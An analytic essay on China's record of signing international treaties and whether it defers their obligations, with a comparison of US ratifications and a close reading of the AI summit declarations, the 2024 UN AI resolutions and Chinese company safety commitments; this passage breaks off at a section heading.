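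These agreements gave China few duties, so it had little to avoid after signing. Its negotiators, like those of most developing countries, had argued that rich countries should act first. If that was evasion, the same is true of India and Brazil. The argument was stronger in 1992, when China was much poorer and emitted far less per person, than it is now.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a clearer case of a deferred obligation. Developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals had an extra ten years to meet the limits, and China didn't join until richer countries agreed to help pay for compliance. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and accepted the London Amendment, which created a fund for this purpose, the same day. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved almost $1.58 billion for China, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

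China was also slow to accept later amendments. It accepted a 1992 amendment 10.4 years after its adoption, a 1997 amendment after 12.7 years and a 1999 amendment after 10.5 years. It took 4.7 years to accept the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which sets exact duties on a group of powerful greenhouse gases called HFCs. Under the schedule in China Development Brief, China had to freeze production and use of HFCs from 2024 and must cut them to 90% of the baseline in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 20% in 2045. It must also report every year on each production facility.

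The effect of a binding schedule depends on how well a country enforces it at home. China reports smuggling cases to the Ozone Secretariat, and in one, customs caught a company exporting 1.5 tonnes of a controlled refrigerant hidden among sponge mats. The authorities confiscated the goods and fined the company 700 yuan, about $100.

### The cases people choose

Eleven treaties are too few for statistical analysis. Anyone who starts from the test ban treaty and the covenant on civil and political rights will find the pattern, because those two cases suggested it. A list made for another purpose is a fairer test, though still an imperfect one.

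The 2008 list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 21 entries on arms control, ten of which give a date of signature. By then China had ratified eight of those ten agreements or brought them into force. Four of the eight took no more than about 18 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took the longest. The other two were the nuclear test ban treaty and a protocol on illegal firearms. China signed the protocol in 2002 but did not ratify it until 2023.

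The list is biased because it leaves out every treaty that China refused to join. The UNRCPD page has blanks for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A state that stays out of a demanding treaty has no gap between signature and ratification to measure, so a table of delays makes it look more willing than it is. However, the refusals also weaken the usual charge that China signs early to gain standing and then defers the duties. If China expected this to work, it could have signed those two bans as well. It seems to have avoided some burdensome duties by not signing at all.

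### What specialists conclude

Samuel Kim, a political scientist who wrote about China at the United Nations from the 1970s onwards, made an earlier version of this charge. He described China's approach as maximising rights while minimising duties. Working mainly from China's statements, votes and payments in UN bodies, he found that its government wanted the status of a great power while paying the dues of a poor country. Almost every government would like more rights and fewer duties, so one would have to show that China does this more than comparable states, and Kim's material is mostly about China.

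In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros used documents and interviews with officials to trace China's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles from 1980 to 2004. He found that China's commitments widened over time, though they went further on nuclear exports than on missiles, and he gave much of the credit to American pressure and incentives. His account supports part of the charge, since China often acted only under outside pressure. It also contradicts the idea of permanent deferral, because China did make commitments and built domestic export controls to carry them out.

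Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) compares China's behavior in international bodies on arms control, the economy, the environment and human rights. Kent examines whether China, after joining, reported as required, changed its laws and cooperated with the spirit of the rules. She concludes that its record is fairly good overall but weak on human rights. This matches the table, where the treaty China has signed but not ratified is about political rights.

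Johnston, whose *Social States* also supplies the learning explanation, interprets the test ban in the opposite way to the critics. China had carried out 45 tests when it signed, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban preserved a large American lead in test data. He argues that China's leaders accepted this partly because they didn't want to be seen as the state that blocked a treaty most of the world supported. If he is right, China made a significant sacrifice by signing the treaty that is the standard example of one requiring little sacrifice. But motives are hard to establish from interviews, and officials have an interest in presenting a concession as principled.

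All of these books predate Xi Jinping's leadership, which began in 2012. In a 2019 article, *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston argues that there is no single international order for China to support or oppose, and that its support is high in some fields and low in others, especially on political rights. In *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2019), Kastner, Pearson and Rector propose that China contributes when an arrangement needs its help and China has no good alternative, holds out for better terms when others need it more than it needs them, and otherwise goes along with what others set up. The Montreal Protocol is a good example of holding out, because a phase-out without China would have failed and China got money for joining.

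None of these studies finds that China consistently signs early and defers later. They disagree about why China accepts treaty duties, and Kim is the most sceptical, but the more recent work gives more weight to a treaty's subject than to any national style.

### The same treaties and the United States

American ratifications make a useful comparison, because the United States is as powerful as China, or more so, and also dislikes outside constraints.

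| Treaty | United States | Compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Only China ratified |
| Covenant on civil and political rights | Signed 1977, ratified 1992 | Only the United States ratified |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ratified 1970 | United States 22 years earlier |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ratified 1975 | United States almost 10 years earlier |
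| Montreal Protocol | Ratified 1988 | United States 3 years earlier |
| UN climate convention | Ratified October 1992 | United States 12 weeks earlier |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified 25 April 1997 | Same day |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | Neither ratified |
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed 1998, not ratified | Only China ratified |
| Paris Agreement | Joined 3 September 2016, later left twice | Same day; China has stayed |
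| High seas agreement | Signed 2023, not ratified by June 2025 | Only China ratified |

The United States has signed but not ratified four of the eleven treaties, and China two. These counts are a limited basis for comparison, partly because Kyoto would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level but required no cut from China. The United States also accepted the older security treaties long before China did. When it ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, it attached reservations and declared that American courts could not apply the covenant directly, which removed much of its force in domestic law.

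A country can also avoid a treaty's duties by withdrawing. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026. China has not withdrawn from any of the nine treaties it has joined. A comparison of ratifications alone would miss this difference, which favours China, although the Paris Agreement requires little of the countries that stay in.

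China and the United States also fail to ratify treaties for different reasons. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the president who had signed it wanted it ratified. An unratified American signature may therefore mean only that a president could not find enough senators. In China, the legislature's Standing Committee works under the Communist Party's leadership, and a vote against a treaty that the leadership wanted would be extraordinary. When China leaves a covenant unratified for 28 years, its leaders have almost certainly chosen to. When it ratifies quickly, they have likewise had no opposition to overcome.

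## What the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi asked of China

The AI summit declarations are not binding, so only their wording can show what China agreed to do. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China and other governments promised to cooperate, support research and meet again the next year. The texts from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 contain even less about severe risks.

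### What the governments promised at Bletchley

In the declaration on the UK government website, the governments "affirm" something five times, "reaffirm" once and "resolve" to do something four times. They never "agree" or "commit" to anything. What they affirm are opinions, for example that AI should be safe and human-centric, or that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The four resolutions concern what governments will do:

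- work together, through existing international bodies, to ensure that AI is safe and human-centric;
- "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to identify and understand frontier risks "and as appropriate act";
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep up a global dialogue and continue research on safety.

A government could do all of this by paying for some research and sending a delegation to the next summit. The declaration also sets an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "building respective risk-based policies". The word "respective" lets each government write its own. China had begun to regulate generative AI that August, so it could reasonably claim to be writing such policies already.

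The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and two passages allow for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The only date it gives for future action is 2024, when the governments look forward to meeting again. No government has to report on anything, and the declaration names no body that could receive a report. It therefore ranks near the bottom on obligation, precision and delegation, the three measures of legal form. It ranks slightly higher on obligation than it could have, because the governments did not expressly deny any intent to create legal duties, whereas states at Helsinki in 1975 did.

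The declaration China endorsed describes the risks of AI fairly specifically but is very vague on how to address them. The governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and warned that people might lose control of AI systems that do not act as intended. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI", which is fair to the promises but not to the passage on risk.

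### Two firmer promises alongside the declaration

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country had committed to nominate experts for a panel. The panel would advise on a scientific report about AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) used weaker wording, saying that all the countries "welcomed" the report and that the panel would include representatives from those taking part. This was the one promise that outsiders could easily check, and China kept it, though doing so required little more from the government than one scientist's time. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the panel for the first full report, in January 2025.

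The other promise was about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan that ten governments, the European Union and a group of leading AI companies supported on 2 November, the summit's second day. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely. The plan isn't binding either, and the governments would invest in testing only "depending on their circumstances". But it is much more precise than the declaration, because it specifies an activity, when it should happen and who should receive the results.

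China endorsed the first day's text but is not among the ten governments that backed the more demanding plan on the second. This does not show that it refused, because it isn't clear that anyone offered it a place in the plan. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China did not back the plan and that its science ministry declined to explain why. Britain had reserved the senior meeting that day for "like-minded" governments, and its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Eighteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including India and Switzerland, are not on the list in their own right.

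### Less about severe risks in Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens by noting that it covers only civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. In Paris the governments affirmed six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, good jobs and environmental sustainability. The statement lists safety among the qualities AI should have, alongside openness and inclusion.

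The most concrete items are a platform for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The platform is the work of its "founding members", so a government could endorse the statement without joining the platform. Italy made this distinction in a note to the Council of the European Union, in which it reserved its decision on one of the initiatives.

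The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. Their statement does not mention catastrophic harm, biotechnology or loss of control. Concordia AI judged that the summit had succeeded in emphasising development and cooperation but had failed to produce concrete safety protocols. The statement also covers human rights and supports two UN bodies that states had agreed in 2024 to create, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

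The New Delhi text is weaker still. The copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments "take note" of something six times, usually an optional charter, platform or set of principles. The words "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear. The governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them, while those in New Delhi noted that deepening their understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" was "important".

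China endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the United States and Britain, which had both turned down the Paris one. The embassy lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reported more than 90, so a few probably joined late.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
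|---|---|---|---|
| What the governments mostly do | Affirm opinions and resolve to cooperate | Affirm priorities and welcome projects | Recognise aims and take note of voluntary schemes |
| Legal duties | None | None | None |
| Future dates | A meeting in 2024 | A list of events in 2025 | None |
| Authority for outsiders | None | None, but support for two planned UN bodies | None |
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology | None named | "Potential security aspects" |
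| Human rights | Included | Included | Absent |

China endorsed all three of these texts but not the Seoul ministerial statement, in which other governments went further on severe risks. As hosts, France and India had their own reasons to shift the focus away from those risks. They wanted to promote investment and wider access, and they renamed the event an "Action" summit and then an "Impact" summit. The contrast with Seoul therefore may not mean that China weakened the declarations it joined.

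Chinese leaders were also using stronger language than the Paris text. Three weeks before the summit, Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior leaders of the Communist Party, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", Chinese officials' term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI reports that officials had not applied the term to international AI competition before. Outsiders can't tell who removed the references to severe risks from the declarations without the negotiating drafts, but China is not the obvious candidate.

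### China's own initiative, two weeks before Bletchley

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure investment. Five days later, China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General, as the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows.

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, used the Initiative's language at Bletchley on 1 November. According to Reuters, he told the summit that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", which appears word for word in the Initiative. His call for a "people-centred approach", reported in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), closely follows another passage in the Initiative. The rest of the delegation also promoted the Initiative, according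 to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Bletchley Declaration both cover misuse, bias, privacy, explainability and the needs of developing countries, and both support safety testing. The Initiative calls for a testing system "based on AI risk levels" and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

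But China also used the Initiative to object to American policy. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase almost certainly refers to American limits on advanced chip sales to China, which the US had tightened the day before Xi's announcement. China also supported talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. The Bletchley Declaration includes none of these points.

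The Initiative does not mention catastrophic harm. It refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" but not to human rights. It addresses military AI, which the summit declarations left out, but only urges major countries to be "prudent and responsible".

The Initiative is no more binding than the declaration, and its most burdensome demand, an end to the chip controls, would fall on the United States, China's main rival. China committed itself to little in its own draft, as most governments probably would.

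Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in the Communist Party's own vocabulary. Officials find an idea easier to defend over the long term if they can trace it to Chinese roots. On this reading, launching the Initiative first was a step towards endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. Singer notes that China treats the two as complementary.

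What officials did at home gives this some support. In the same week as the Bletchley summit, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, told a meeting of a national standards committee that the Initiative should be a guiding framework for standards. This is according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. If ideas found in both the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, such as testing by level of risk, entered Chinese standards, they would more likely be attributed to the Initiative.

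However, the timing also fits other explanations. Beijing was hosting the Belt and Road Forum anyway, where a head of state usually wants something to announce. A government that mainly wanted to write the rules would also have published its own draft before another country's summit.

Singer's other example is the Chinese company commitments of December 2024, which came seven months after the Seoul text they resemble. He thought they might still lead more firms to join the Seoul commitments. His reading would be stronger if Chinese versions regularly came before China joined an agreement and rarely appeared when it stayed out, but two examples are too few to show that.

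### What endorsing cost China and what it gained

China made some small concessions at Bletchley. One was accepting a reference to human rights, but it had already accepted such language in 2021, when all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

China also accepted the declaration's passage on catastrophic harm, which goes beyond the Initiative. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, suggest that countries may agree more easily on vague long-term risks than on present harms such as disinformation. If they are right, this passage was among the easiest parts of the declaration for China to accept, even though its wording was the most striking.

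China's support for a British-led process was a larger concession, because it had just said that talks on an international AI institution belonged in the UN. It also put up with a public slight when Britain left Wu off the list of participants and out of the group photograph for the senior meeting on the second day. Reuters mentions possible reasons, including his junior rank and criticism from British lawmakers who had not wanted China at the summit. The day after the meeting, Wu's ministry confirmed that he had attended, which suggests that taking part mattered to Beijing.

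China would have found it hard to join similar talks elsewhere. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, the record of a discussion that a British research group held before Bletchley, notes that China would probably be shut out of talks in the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Some participants also thought that China would be more likely to reject rules that Western states had begun to write without it. The British chair's summary mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative alongside work by the G20 and the UN. So China got a place in a Western-led process and some recognition for its own text, in return for endorsing a declaration that changed nothing at home.

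Sunak needed China's agreement as well. He had defended the invitation by saying that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and The Independent quoted him admitting before the summit that he couldn't be certain China would come. China may have used that need to obtain changes in the text. The passages on the development gap and national circumstances would have suited China, but also India, Kenya and Brazil.

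China had more to gain in Paris. A foreign ministry spokesman, whose answer is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, linked Zhang's visit to a May 2024 joint statement with France in which China had said it was willing to take part. Zhang's attendance therefore also kept a promise to France. He told the summit that China had always taken part in AI governance with a "highly responsible attitude", according to China's State Council (2025). Chinese state media also made use of the United States' absence from the summit statement. In *China pursues AI to benefit all*, Cao (2025) wrote in China Daily that this absence gave China's own Initiative "greater relevance".

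China gave something up by endorsing the declarations, but probably less than it gained. The texts alone can't show why it endorsed them or whether it acted on them, so that evidence has to come from what Chinese companies and regulators did.

China's part in the New Delhi summit, which overlapped with Chinese New Year, was much less prominent. NDTV reported beforehand that Chen Jiachange, a vice minister of science and technology, would lead the delegation, a return to the rank China had sent to Bletchley. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, a research institute on AI governance, says that officials from two ministries attended and that one of its scholars made detailed suggestions on the final documents, so a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* exaggerated in calling Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

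India and China were also repairing their relations, which gave Beijing a reason to support the host whatever the text contained. China sought little attention when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If it had endorsed these declarations mainly for prestige, it would probably have sought more, so by then joining them may have become routine.

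## The two UN resolutions of 2024 and what followed them

China drafted one of the two 2024 UN resolutions, 78/311, so it had more control over that text than over any of the summit declarations and could try to place the burdens on other countries. If China agrees only to texts that place no burden on it, resolution 78/311 should make demands mainly of other countries, and the American-led resolution 78/265 should contain little that China would mind. The texts support the first expectation better than the second.

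### How the United States won China's support

American officials negotiated the US resolution with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (Lederer, 2024). One official told Defense One (2024) that these countries had offered "thousands" of suggestions. The talks took nearly four months, according to the *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), issued on the day of adoption. Developing countries obtained new language on AI's threat to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband to make access to AI fair, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

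China was not one of the 55 sponsors named on the draft of 11 March 2024. EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives the same total three days later, so China probably joined in the week before the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March. According to Axios, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, had been trying to win China's support since December. The final wording was already public when China added its name, so it knew what it was supporting.

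China's co-sponsorship mattered because it let American diplomats present the resolution as something rivals could agree on. The United States did not need China's support to pass it, since more than 100 governments, over half the membership, had signed up as co-sponsors before the Assembly met.

China did not explain at the meeting why it co-sponsored the American draft. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), Thomas-Greenfield introduces the draft, an official reads out the new sponsors, including China, and the Assembly adopts the text. China may have liked the long passages on helping poorer countries, wanted to appear cooperative, or wanted American support for a draft of its own, which the United States co-sponsored in July. The two countries may have agreed to support each other's drafts, or each may have found nothing objectionable in the other's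 text.

### What the two texts contain

The table compares the main provisions. The entries for 78/265 come from the draft of 11 March, which the Assembly adopted.

| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI outside the military | AI outside the military |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights when they cooperate on AI |
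| Risks | Discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, intrusions on privacy, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", with bias the main example |
| Safety measures | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, labels on AI-generated content | Measures against bias |
| Help for poorer countries | The Assembly "calls upon" states to assist | The Assembly "encourages" states, especially developed ones, to do more |
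| Trade and data | Cooperation on "trusted cross-border data flows" | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Sponsors on the first draft | 55 | 28 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 123 | 143 |

The human rights paragraph of 78/265 is the most demanding passage in either resolution. It calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be run in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Following it might require China to change how its police use AI for surveillance, which human rights groups have criticised for years. But each government decides for itself whether its systems comply, so China could co-sponsor the resolution without admitting that the paragraph applied to anything it was doing. China had also accepted human rights language on AI at UNESCO in 2021.

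Resolution 78/265 is detailed on safety but weakly worded. One paragraph lists seventeen ways for states to promote trustworthy AI, including identifying and testing for risks before a system's release and letting outsiders report its faults. The Assembly only encourages these, "where appropriate" and in line with each state's priorities and approach to regulation. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs. The preamble lists similar risks and omits people losing control of an AI system, which China and others had accepted as a concern at Bletchley less than five months earlier.

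Another provision of 78/265 goes against Chinese policy to some extent. It asks states to cooperate, "where feasible", on making their rules for cross-border data flows more consistent, and China restricts the transfer of many kinds of data abroad. Accepting the provision was a concession because it could bring outside pressure on those restrictions, but a small one because of the words "where feasible".

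China's resolution, 78/311, has less on all of this. It repeats most of the American resolution's definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the reference to human rights, but leaves out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" does not appear anywhere in it. It also changes the American wording that badly designed or misused AI systems "pose risks" to "could pose potential risks". Some of these differences come from its narrower subject, which is building skills and infrastructure in developing countries. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general". The narrower subject does not fully explain the missing privacy language, because a country building its first AI systems also has to decide how to protect personal data.

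Both texts leave out military AI. Fu told reporters in July that the military side was also very important and that China broadly supported other countries' plan for a separate resolution on it, ABC News reported. China's votes on military AI are a better test of his statement.

### Who would bear the costs

Rich countries would pay for most of what 78/311 recommends. The Assembly encourages member states, "in particular developed countries and those developing countries in a position to ...", to share knowledge, train people, provide technical assistance, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". China calls itself a developing country, so it can decide for itself whether it is in a position to help. The resolution sets no funding amounts. UN agencies have to do their part within their existing resources.

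The American-led text, 78/265, contains similar requests in slightly stronger language. In it the Assembly "calls upon" member states to assist developing countries and lists seven ways to do it, including "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, technical assistance and financing. UN drafters usually treat "calls upon" as firmer than "encourages". China's draft, 78/311, places most of its requests on richer states, but this doesn't distinguish it from the earlier American one. Thomas-Greenfield told the General Assembly that the United States understood "mutually agreed terms" to mean "a voluntary basis", which left her government free to decide what it would spend. China's text uses the same phrase about technology transfer, so under the same reading its request is also optional.

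The business provision shows most clearly how the two drafts differ in whom they would burden. In 78/311 the Assembly calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, from design to use. On the day of adoption, Fu used this provision against the United States. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News, Fu called the rule a sanction, said it did not foster an inclusive business environment and asked the United States to withdraw it. The South China Morning Post also quotes him as saying a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody.

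This supports the view that China wanted a text it could use in its technology dispute with the United States. ABC News reports that he applied the provision to investment. The report does not mention export controls, the limits on chip sales that China had attacked in its Global AI Governance Initiative the previous October. The same argument easily applies to them, because a chip ban aimed at China is at least as plainly discriminatory as an investment ban. China could also use a passage in the preamble expressing concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, since it often describes unilateral sanctions in such terms.

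But China accepted much weaker language in the resolution than it had used in the Initiative:

- The Initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" and disruption of the AI supply chain. The resolution mentions neither.
- The Initiative speaks of "equal rights" to develop and use AI. The resolution has "equal opportunities", together with respect for intellectual property.
- The Initiative supports talks within the UN on a new institution to govern AI. In the resolution the Assembly supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", which is a role it already had.

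The last difference matters because Fu said that China proposed the resolution partly to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, and the text does not give the UN that role. China held four rounds of consultations with other member states, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). It either left the stronger language out from the start or dropped it later. Either way, it chose broad support over a text that would have served its case against the United States more directly.

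The provision did little for China either. The Treasury issued its final investment rule in October 2024, less than four months after the United States co-sponsored the resolution. Foreign companies could also cite the provision against China, which blocks many foreign online services.

### Why the United States sponsored China's text

The United States had little reason to stay out of the Chinese-led resolution. The day after it was adopted, Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission to the UN, said diplomats had negotiated the text to "further the vision and approach" that the United States had set out in March. The text largely supports his claim. It reaffirms the March resolution, 78/265, repeats that resolution's main definition and commits the Assembly to bridging digital divides in almost the same words. China's foreign ministry commended the United States for taking part in the consultations,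 according to Global Times.

By co-sponsoring, the United States also denied China the chance to portray the US as opposing poorer countries' access to AI. It agreed to be listed alongside Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, which had all sponsored China's first draft.

### What the lists of sponsors add

The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, which can hide what members think of a text, so their adoption is weak evidence of China's views. A state that joins a consensus with doubts can put them on record afterwards in an "explanation of position". After the Assembly adopted 78/265 in March with no recorded dissent, Mexico's delegate tried to give one, but the president ruled that she had asked too late, after members had moved on to another item. She objected that she had asked in time and had not been called.

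The General Assembly adopted the July resolution by consensus, without a vote. The China Daily article describes it as passing "with over 140 countries saying yes", but those countries were its sponsors.

According to the sponsor lists in UN General Assembly records, 104 of the 193 member states sponsored both resolutions, 19 sponsored only the American-led one, 39 sponsored only the Chinese-led one, and 31 sponsored neither. Most states that wanted to support UN work on AI were evidently willing to sponsor drafts from two rival powers in the same year. Of the 123 states that sponsored the American text, 85% also sponsored the Chinese one, compared with 56% of the 70 states that did not sponsor the American text.

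The states that sponsored only one text seem to have chosen largely on the basis of their relations with the country leading it. Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus sponsored only China's, while India, the Philippines and Lithuania, which all had disputes with China, sponsored only the American one. Of the eleven UN members that had diplomatic relations with Taiwan at the time, five sponsored the American text and none sponsored the Chinese one. The content of the Chinese text probably doesn't explain this, since states such as Paraguay and Palau are unlikely to have had a special objection to AI training for developing countries.

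China's co-sponsorship in March is somewhat more informative than its place among 123 names suggests. Russia and Cuba had also negotiated with the Americans over the text, but neither co-sponsored it. If China had wanted to keep its distance from an American initiative, it could have done the same without consequence, and the resolution would still have passed. Its decision to join is fair evidence that it wanted to be seen cooperating with the United States on AI. It is weak evidence of China's views on binding rules, because a government opposed to them could also have wanted to be seen cooperating.

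### Training and other help from China

China promised to supply some of the help that its resolution requests. If it then supplied a good part of that help, it would be wrong to say that the resolution only makes requests of others. In September 2024, China and Zambia co-hosted a meeting at the UN to follow up on the resolution, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* describes as an effort to help member states understand AI and share its benefits. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an action plan on AI capacity-building there, in which China promised ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia started a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which is the UN's name for an informal group of states that meet to promote a cause.

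China has delivered some of this. Its foreign ministry held a first workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, shortly before Wang's announcement. In May 2025, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025) reported that China and its partners were expanding training and cooperation in developing countries under the resolution. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and "expanding" could mean a few more seminars or many. In the same article, Fu again promised to protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing", the stronger language that China had left out of its resolution.

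The promise of ten programmes is more precise than anything in the resolution because it has a number and a deadline, so outsiders can check whether China kept it. But the number of programmes measures China's activity, not what other countries gain. Computing power, long-term staff or funding for data centres would cost far more than a week of lectures for visiting officials, and would do more to close the gap that the resolution describes. A fair assessment of China's contribution would therefore need the budget and some evidence of what participants could do afterwards.

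Even modest training is evidence against the claim that China placed every burden on others, because China took on tasks that the resolution did not require of it. These tasks also serve its interests, since officials who learn on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them, and grateful governments may support China elsewhere at the UN. Aid programmes by other powers have similar motives. The spending shows that China will pay for influence over how other countries use AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept limits on its own use.

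### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 states agreed to create two UN bodies on AI, neither of which covers military AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set out how they would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the technology's risks and effects. The report may inform governments but not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

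During the 2025 negotiations, China generally held that AI governance belonged in the UN. Fu repeated in May that China was committed to inclusive AI development within the UN framework. The US had moved the other way since its change of administration. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan objected that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and were open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A month later the Assembly adopted the terms of the two bodies without a vote, but this consensus did not signify American support.

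The disagreement became visible in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as reported in WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia. The other 72 members did not vote. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said, in remarks quoted by Newsday, that her country would not cede authority to bodies open to influence from "authoritarian regimes".

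Unlike a consensus, this vote shows that China chose to vote in favor when it could have opposed or abstained. Another 116 countries also voted in favor, so the vote hardly distinguishes China from most of the world. The United States voted differently, although less than two years earlier it had brought AI to the General Assembly because it wanted, in Sullivan's words, "a truly global conversation".

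China gave up little by supporting the panel. The experts cannot inspect a laboratory or require a company to hand over test results, and no government has to act on their report. They could publish findings that embarrass China, a small risk that a very cautious government might have avoided. China also has more to gain in the UN than in most other places where governments discuss AI. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, many developing countries are on good terms with China, and China does not need an invitation, as it did for the Bletchley summit.

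The vote is consistent with both the view that China mainly wants to help write the rules and the criticism that it supports any measure that imposes no obligations on it. The Dialogue in Geneva could not show which explanation is better, because a government can make a generous speech there without accepting any obligation. A better test would be how China responds if the panel requests information it normally withholds, such as records of serious AI incidents.

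## What Chinese companies promised and what they did

Outsiders can check company commitments more easily than summit declarations, because they can see whether a company has published a safety framework. By February 2025, three Chinese companies had joined the Seoul Commitments, which include a promise to stop work on a model if they can't make it safe enough. Seventeen had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which don't include that promise.

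One would expect those numbers if Chinese companies agreed mainly to what is easy for them, as critics say their government does. But many of the seventeen don't build frontier AI, and several Western companies have since backed away from the promise to stop.

### Who signed which text

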